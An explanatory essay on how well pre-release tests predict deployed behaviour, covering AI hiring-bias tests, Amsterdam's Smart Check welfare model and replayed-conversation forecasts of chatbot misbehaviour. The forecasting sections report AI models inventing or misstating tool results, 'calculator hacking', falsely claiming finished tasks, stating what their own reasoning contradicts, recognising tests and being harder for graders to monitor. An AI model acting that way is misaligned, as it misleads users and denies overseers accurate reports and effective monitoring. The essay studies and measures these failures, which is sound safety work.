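Even the most detailed prompts in these experiments are tests. Karvonen and Marks note that their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, which almost any real employer would include. Roy and colleagues used full job descriptions and tested a complete screening set-up, but they designed the set-up themselves and a language model wrote the CVs. Models may also recognise some of these prompts as tests of discrimination. That could help explain why short prompts produced so little bias, but Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether it happened.

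Tamkin and colleagues call studying decisions in real applications the "gold standard", but note that this is expensive and raises privacy and ethical problems. An employer could avoid some of these problems by running a paired test on copies of its own applications. It would change the names and pronouns on the copies, run them through its usual software with the usual prompt and cut-off, and discard the results after comparing them so that no applicants were affected. It could repeat the test without the anti-bias instruction to see whether the instruction helps. The copies would look almost exactly like the model's normal input, so little would mark them as a test.

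This would take a manageable number of applications. If *d* is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ, estimating the gap to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence takes about *d* × (1.96 / 0.01)² pairs. That is about 2,200 pairs for a model like GPT-3.5, where *d* is 5.8%, and about 5,800 for one like Llama-3.1-8B. A large employer may receive that many applications in a few weeks.

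The employer should also compare how often real applicants from each group succeed, because a paired test misses the effects of career breaks, colleges and hobbies. New York City has required a version of this comparison since July 2023. Gaebler and colleagues explain that an independent auditor must divide each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If 20% of Black applicants and 25% of White applicants are selected, the ratio is 0.8, the threshold US regulators use to flag possible discrimination. The ratio alone cannot show whether the model is biased or the applicants differ in their qualifications. The law lets employers decide whether it applies to them and does not require them to act on a bad result. Only 19 audits became public in the law's first six months.

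Court cases may produce more evidence. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The alleged race and gender bias is the opposite of what most recent paired tests found. Both could be right, since a system might slightly favour a Black candidate's name and still reject Black applicants more often because of other things in their CVs. Finding out would require Workday's real applications and decisions. It would also require records of whom employers interviewed, because recruiters often follow a biased recommendation but can overrule it.

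## Do bias fixes survive first use? Amsterdam's welfare model

Records of real applications and decisions are hard to get from employers, but some exist for Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms, asked the city for documents in 2023 and received code, technical papers and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back totals, which the journalists had to trust. Officials couldn't exactly reproduce some of their earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall picture.

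Cases like this are scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves inside the organisations that use it.

### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

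Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and show less bias than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main purpose as keeping people out of debt, because recipients must repay any benefits they were not entitled to. In one internal forecast, the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

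Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged every application scoring above 0.56. The city chose an explainable boosting machine so that staff could see what raised a score. This type of model mostly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic.

The 15 characteristics did not include gender, nationality or age, and the designers also avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check did not use this information but still turned out to be biased, probably because some of the remaining characteristics were correlated with nationality and gender.

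The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### Four measures of one model

Lighthouse published these figures for the first version of the model. The last two rows follow from the others.

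| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate (calculated) | 44% | 59% |

For example, 13.70 / 25.86 is 53%, which is the share of Dutch applicants with sound applications, so their base rate is 47%.

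The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to have done nothing wrong than flagged non-Dutch applicants.

The size of the bias also depends on the measure. Lighthouse reports that non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, which matches the ratio of the false positive shares (17.68 / 13.70 = 1.29). Among people with sound applications, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged (43.88 / 25.86 = 1.70).

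The city decided to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations harm people, and officials wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

The drawback of their choice is that a model can meet the city's standard while non-Dutch applicants who filled in everything correctly still run a higher risk of investigation than Dutch applicants who did the same. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, which would meet the standard. With the base rates in the table, among applicants whose applications were sound, it would flag 28% of the Dutch (15 / 53) and 37% of the non-Dutch (15 / 40).

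### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ between groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot be equal across them on all of these measures. To see why, let *b* be a group's base rate and TPR its true positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people the model flagged correctly, or one minus the false discovery rate.

1. Correctly flagged people make up *b* × TPR of the group.
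2. For each of them there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrongly flagged people. The false positive share is therefore *b* × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. People with sound applications make up 1 − *b* of the group. Dividing the false positive share by this gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For Dutch applicants this is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%.

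If the city had given both groups a false discovery rate of 36% and a true positive rate of 52%, only the first term of the formula would have differed between them, and the false positive rates would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 43% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had instead set both false positive rates to 25% and kept both false discovery rates at 36%, the model would have had to catch 50% of the faulty Dutch applications and only 30% of the faulty non-Dutch ones.

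The formula does not imply Lighthouse's stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A poor model can have unnecessary gaps on several measures, and a more accurate one may narrow them all. In Amsterdam, however, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially when the city later narrowed the gap in false positives.

### Reweighting the past cases

In May 2022, the city's analysts tried the first model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch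 applicants and women more often.

The analysts then reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave more weight to Western applicants whom staff had labelled investigation-worthy and less to those whom staff had cleared. For non-Western applicants they did the reverse. This invented example shows a common way to choose the weights, though the city's exact numbers may have been different:

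| Past cases | Number | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, cleared | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, cleared | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Each case's weight is the number of cases there would be with the same nationality group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. During training, a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts 1.25 times as much as a mistake on a case with a weight of 1. In the original data, 60% of non-Western cases were investigation-worthy, against 40% of Western ones, so the model could reduce its errors by giving higher scores to anyone with characteristics typical of non-Western applicants. In the weighted data, both figures are 50%, so those higher scores no longer reduce its errors.

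If the original difference came from prejudiced investigators, the weights remove their influence. If one group really did make more errors, the weights remove a real difference, and the model will tend to underestimate risk in that group and overestimate it in the other.

On the pre-pilot applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city had not tried to correct any other bias, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse found that the correction had widened this gap, which the city had not checked for.

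This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the city tested the correction on the same applications that had revealed the problem. If analysts also used those applications to set the weights, some of the improvement would not carry over to new ones. The experts had also re-investigated only applications that the first model flagged, so they had not checked the additional ones that the reweighted model would have flagged.

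### The pilot

According to Lighthouse, the pilot ran from June to August 2023, though *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, gives April as the start. Staff ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

This time the model was biased in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, which defeated its main purpose, and its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' flags.

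The city's own evaluation was more favourable. It found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive, according to *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account on the website Openresearch.amsterdam. The disagreement may be partly about whether to count false positives or measure them as a share of all flags. For example, if caseworkers flag 100 people, 55 of them wrongly, and the model flags 150, 80 of them wrongly, the number of false positives rises but their share falls from 55% to 53%. The evaluation may have used the share, since one of the pilot's goals was to reduce the proportion of false positives.

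A direct comparison with caseworkers would have helped, but the model had replaced their first screening. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications. According to the Algorithm Register, an employee checked each flagged application to decide whether it deserved investigation, and so already knew the model's result. Any comparison therefore has to use caseworkers' results from an earlier period, with different applicants.

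Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why did the bias change direction?

Lighthouse finds it hard to attribute the model's worse performance to any one cause. Evaluation awareness cannot be a cause, because the model is a formula with 15 inputs and cannot distinguish a pilot from a test.

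The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. If half of the training cases were investigation-worthy and the scores were accurate probabilities for those cases, a case at the threshold of 0.56 had odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. If only 7% of real applications are investigation-worthy, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075. An application at the threshold then has odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To keep the original standard of 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was too low and the city could easily have raised it. This part of the failure supports the statistical view, which attributes such failures to changes in the data.

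The fall in base rates does not explain the direction of the bias. It can change the share of each group wrongly flagged even when error rates stay the same, but here it would have produced a bias in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flags 15% of each group, and its false positive rates are 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones. If both base rates dropped to 7% and the false positive rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch ones. With the Dutch base rate at 7%, the non-Dutch one would have to be above 29% for the model to wrongly flag a larger share of Dutch applicants.

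This calculation uses base rates from Lighthouse's table, and the rates among pre-pilot applications may have been lower. But those applications were also real, so if their base rates were lower, most of the fall in base rates happened before the pilot and can't explain what changed during it.

A wider change in the population could explain the reversal. The pre-pilot applications dated from the pandemic, when different people may have been losing their jobs. If the sound applications from women and Dutch people in 2023 looked more like the faulty ones in the training data, the false positive rates for both groups would have risen. This explanation would also support the statistical view. However, some change in the population could explain almost any result, and Lighthouse reports no direct evidence for this one.

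Subjective labels are another possible explanation. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants, the same groups caseworkers had wrongly flagged earlier. It would be odd for the model and the caseworkers to make the same mistakes independently. In both cases, city employees decided whether a flag was justified. If they cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily, both the model and the caseworkers would appear biased against these groups.

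This explanation fits the view that tests measure the wrong behaviour, because the "errors" would partly reflect the opinions of the staff who judged them. It also fits the institutional view, since a developer who examined only the model would fall into what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap. But the pre-pilot test also relied on the judgement of city experts, and in that test the first model appeared biased against men and non-Dutch applicants. For the explanation to hold, the standard for judging errors would have to have changed between the two tests, perhaps because the pilot's decisions had real consequences.

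Correcting only for nationality explains some of the other gaps, because it left the bias against men in place and increased the bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that fairness between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would not guarantee fairness to, for example, women with a migration background. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 of 100 Dutch men, 10 of 100 Dutch women, 10 of 100 migrant men and 20 of 100 migrant women. It wrongly flags 15% each of Dutch people, migrants, men and women, but migrant women are twice as likely as migrant men to be wrongly flagged.

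The weights may also have overcorrected for nationality, which could explain why the model became biased against Dutch applicants. They do not explain the change for women, because the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often in the pre-pilot test. This explanation mainly supports the critics of narrow tests, since the city measured and corrected one disparity while others remained.

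Finally, the reversal could partly be chance. The 22% figure is a ratio, and how much it means depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The next table assumes that the pilot had 800 men and 800 women:

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 34% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 16% |
| 20% | 24.4% | 3% |
| 30% | 36.6% | 0.5% |

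The first model's false positive shares of 14% and 18% lie between the second and third rows, where chance is a plausible explanation but not the most likely one. Lighthouse also obtained results for eight ways of dividing applicants into groups. If the model treated everyone alike and the eight comparisons were independent, at least one would still look statistically significant at the 5% level about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). A difference due to chance would not support any of the competing views. It would mean that the pilot was too small and that the apparent success before it may also have been partly luck.

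### The city's defenders and its critics

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. A pilot of any size can only limit how large a gap between groups is likely to be, and cannot prove that there is no gap. The city needed to decide in advance how large a gap it would accept.

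The local court of audit had raised a similar point that autumn, when it advised the city's executive to discuss with councillors how certain they should be that an algorithm is unbiased. The executive accepted this advice in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter about algorithms in general. It also argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than caseworkers, and that caseworkers' bias is at least as hard to detect.

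Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, makes a related objection to the decision to stop. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. The criticism is fair, particularly as the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. But it is at least as good a reason to correct the caseworkers' bias as to continue with a model that wrongly flagged the same groups.

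Other critics had objections that did not depend on the pilot's results. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city, called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that using age to predict fraud was discriminatory, and the city removed age and some other variables. The council also thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That percentage is roughly consistent with the city's own figures. If caseworkers flag 7% of people and more than half of investigations find nothing, they find problems in fewer than 3.5% of all cases.

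In November 2023, De Zwart recommended stopping. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, he argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He acknowledged that officials had used all the recommended tools for responsible AI but thought they were solving the wrong problem. He suggested instead building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Measuring false positives cannot resolve his objection, because it concerns whether the city should score applicants at all.

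### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to recalculate the gaps between groups at higher thresholds, using the city's existing scores for only the pilot applications that investigators had checked. If the gaps disappeared at a threshold that flagged about 7% of applicants, the low threshold probably caused them. If they remained, raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations without making the model fair.

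To test for overcorrection, the city could run both the original and the reweighted model on the pilot applications and have investigators check every application either one flagged. If the original model still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, the weights caused the reversal. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, the population or the labels must have changed.

Two investigators could then judge the same files independently, with names, gender and nationality removed. If the gaps shrank, the earlier labels had probably depended on who the applicant was. Other details in a file can reveal the same information, so the test would be imperfect.

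The city would also have to investigate a random sample of applications that the model had not flagged. Without that sample, it can calculate the false positive share and the false discovery rate, but it cannot reliably measure base rates or false positive rates, so it cannot tell which of them changed. *Risk profiling for social welfare re-examination* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), by a Dutch advisory commission, recommends combining different ways of selecting people for checks, including random samples, to break feedback loops. It concerns checks on people who already receive welfare, but the same reasoning applies to new applicants.

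Randomly assigning new applications to the model or a caseworker would provide the missing comparison, as long as the same investigators judged both sets of flags without knowing which came from the model.

All of this would take more applications than the pilot had. If the true shares of wrongly flagged people were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, the city would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is four times the size of the pilot. At the same pace, collecting that many applications would take about a year, which is how long de Koning had asked for.

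## Can more realistic tests predict behaviour after release?

Amsterdam learned how its corrected model treated people only by using it on real applicants. But the developer of a popular chatbot already has records of millions of conversations with the previous version, which it can use to make a test more like real use. It can then check the test's predictions after release.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

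The simplest correction is to weight each test result by how often that situation comes up in real use. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of medical questions and 10% of questions about a certain poison. On a benchmark, the poison questions look ten times worse. But if medical questions make up 5% of real conversations and the poison questions make up 0.01%, then in 100,000 conversations the chatbot will give about 50 harmful medical answers and one harmful answer about the poison.

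In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They suggest converting these rates with the formula

failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind.

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. The refusal rates come from an earlier version of AIR-BENCH, and the shares come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

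| Kind of request | Refused in the test | Share of real queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column is calculated using the formula. The last two results appear to be swapped in the paper's own table. The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but it would produce about six times as many failures on sexual requests.

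The formula assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test items. Benchmark authors often pick difficult prompts, so the formula's results may be much too high.

Developers can also weight test results by the number of people who use a product. In a small test about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The weighted figure would help a regulator decide which company to inspect first, while a parent choosing between the two products would want the unweighted rate.

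Severity is harder to include because a few extreme cases can dominate the total. Yu and colleagues estimate that a platform with 1,000 daily users might face about $10,000 a year in copyright damages. They use a typical award of $31,591, averaged on a logarithmic scale. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average award and the expected annual damages are both about 13 times higher.

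A developer can weight a failure this way only after linking it to a kind of request, but some misbehaviour appears in ordinary conversations that nobody would think to include in a safety test.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids having to choose the situations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

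1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model that checks each reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
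5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine kinds of misaligned action, such as inventing search results.

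The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The team therefore could not have fitted the GPT-5.4 forecasts to the results, but the main ones date from after the release.

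### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not show a change. That is a real weakness in a test, but outside extremism the difference was much smaller, with the simulation predicting nine of ten changes and the prompts predicting seven.

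The 92% also covers only changes that turned out to be large, which nobody can identify before release. A developer needs to know how often a prediction of a large change is right. For disallowed content, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. That is accurate enough to justify a closer look at a model before release.

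The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied greatly in quality. These are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
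| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation suggested that this had almost disappeared, but it had become three times as common, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The simulation did much better on invented tool results, correctly forecasting that the rate would triple.

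Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because common misbehaviour tends to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both.

The formal comparison gave a similar result. If a forecast sets the rate at *p*, and *K* out of *N* real replies show the behaviour, the forecast's score is

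−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where lower is better. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Its success with invented tool results almost exactly offset its failure with statements that the model's own reasoning contradicted, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates really did change by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation came closer than "no change" in eight.

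A "no change" forecast can never give a developer any warning, so the developer may reasonably prefer a simulation even if it is no more accurate on average. But an occasional 21-fold error makes it hard to decide which of the simulation's warnings to believe.

The simulation beat the difficult prompts on average (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected a mistake in that comparison after seeing the outcomes and do not count the result as confirmation. The forecasts registered before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

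### Where the errors came from

Forecasts could be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by simulating GPT-5.4 twice, once on GPT-5.2's conversations and once on GPT-5.4's own, which were available only after release. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two parts:

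forecast / actual = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual rate).

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed conversations. In the second, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. Suppose the environment halves the rate and the old conversations raise it by 50%. The forecast will then be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the actual rate. It is only 25% too low because the two errors partly cancel, although either one alone would put it off by 50%.

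The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since dealt with this difference.

This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. It is also some evidence that changes in the data don't cause every failure. But the four models were similar products released within seven months, so there was little reason for conversations to change much.

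Rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week even for the same model, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. Changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions between releases may explain some of this variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Simulating tools

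A chatbot's reply depends mostly on the conversation, which a developer can replay. When an agent edits files and searches databases, its actions also depend on what those files and databases contained at the time. Testing an unreleased model on the live systems would be risky because it could delete or leak data.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the response to each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of that conversation, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

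To check the realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated run and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is no better than guessing. A stronger model might still notice a difference. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in its real work at OpenAI, which is a more useful check.

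The method also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The agreement on GPT-5.4's own tasks can't show whether this prediction was right, because GPT-5.5 was a new model.

OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts from replayed Codex tasks. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

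### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside a company cannot see its users' conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations from WildChat could be used instead. There was little reason to expect this to work, because the conversations were two to three years old, about two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

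Forecasts based on WildChat's older conversations were less accurate but still useful. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, although the old conversations contained no examples of it.

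For the six kinds of misbehaviour most related to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to study a chatbot, but would need other data to study an agent that works with tools.

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. One possible reason is that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll also offer, is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as inventing facts. If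 so, neither ranking would provide much information about rare, dangerous behaviour.

### What replayed conversations leave out

Tests built from past conversations can miss new ways people will use a model. If a new model can manage someone's bank account, people will ask it to, but the old conversations will contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues say that their results should not reassure anyone about a sudden change in what a model can do. This limit is serious because developers most need a forecast when such changes happen.

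The new model also writes only one reply. The earlier replies come from the old model, so the test doesn't show how the new model handles its own earlier mistakes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That result may hold for typical chats but not for long conversations, in which OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken.

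A grader's errors can go unnoticed because the same grader produces both the forecast and the "actual" rate. Suppose a model misleads users in 20 of every 100,000 replies and the grader catches half of these cases. The forecast and the measured rate after release will both be 10, so the method will look perfect. Graders can also flag harmless replies. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 got a low score on a test for hateful content because of requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

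Graders often rely on the model's chain of thought to recognise deception, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could therefore have been flagged less partly because graders missed some of its misbehaviour.

Real conversations contain fewer signs of a test than traditional evaluations do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all of the traditional evaluations. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. In a real forecast, a new model always continues an older model's conversations, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remain after such rewriting. OpenAI should therefore repeat the comparison with a new model.

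The method provides little evidence about fairness so far. None of the 20 categories covers differences in how a model treats different groups, and removing identifying information from the conversations makes such differences harder to measure. The closest equivalent for hiring is the paired test on copies of an employer's own applications.

### Harms too rare to sample

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, e^(−*np*) must equal 0.05, which gives *np* ≈ 3.0, so a tester needs about 3/*p* conversations.

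| How often the failure occurs | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 0.003% (3 in 100,000) | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

OpenAI says the practical limit of its experiments is about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen ten times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations, but a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss it.

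Seeing a failure once may also not be enough for anyone to recognise a new problem. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed they would find any that appeared at least ten times. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, a 95% chance of seeing it at least ten times requires about 15.7/*p* conversations, or 157 million for a one-in-ten-million failure. They found nothing new in GPT-5.4. They also report that the search would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to them.

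Testers can reduce these numbers by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose a filter can pick out 1% of conversations that contain 90% of the failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations then occurs about nine times in a million within that 1%, so the tester needs to replay only about 330,000 of those conversations. The developer still needs about 33 million conversations to filter and must know enough about the failure to build the filter.

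*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a sample of questions to forecast the risk of dangerous answers across the much larger number that a released model will receive. A model that answers a question safely may still have had a small chance of answering it dangerously. The method estimates this chance for each question in the sample and extrapolates from the distribution of the highest estimates, so it can produce a forecast even if no dangerous answer appears in the test. The extrapolation depends on the sample being representative of the extreme cases, and the paper does not study what happens when the kinds of questions change.

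None of these methods removes the need for testers who deliberately try to make a model fail. In an afternoon, these testers can find a failure that would take 30 million ordinary conversations to appear, although they usually can't tell how often it will happen in real use.

### Releasing in stages and watching what happens

Before releasing a new model to everyone, a developer can also give it to a small share of users and monitor the results. The model then runs in the real environment instead of a simulated one, where it uses real tools, deals with its own mistakes and responds to people who are reacting to its new abilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests small trials of this kind. It also proposes tracking the highest estimated chance of a dangerous answer during use, so that developers are warned before one occurs.

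The obvious drawback is that the harm is real. A developer who waits until it has a 95% chance of having seen a failure should expect about three failures by then, however small *p* is, since *np* = 3. If its monitoring catches only one failure in ten, it should expect about 30. This may be acceptable for calculator hacking, but not for help with a biological weapon.

Small trials are also slow to reveal rare problems. Suppose a product has 10 million conversations a day and 1% of them go to the new model. A failure that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 conversations will probably appear on the first day, but one that occurs in 1 of every 10 million could take 300 days to appear. After a full release, the rarer failure would probably appear within three days.

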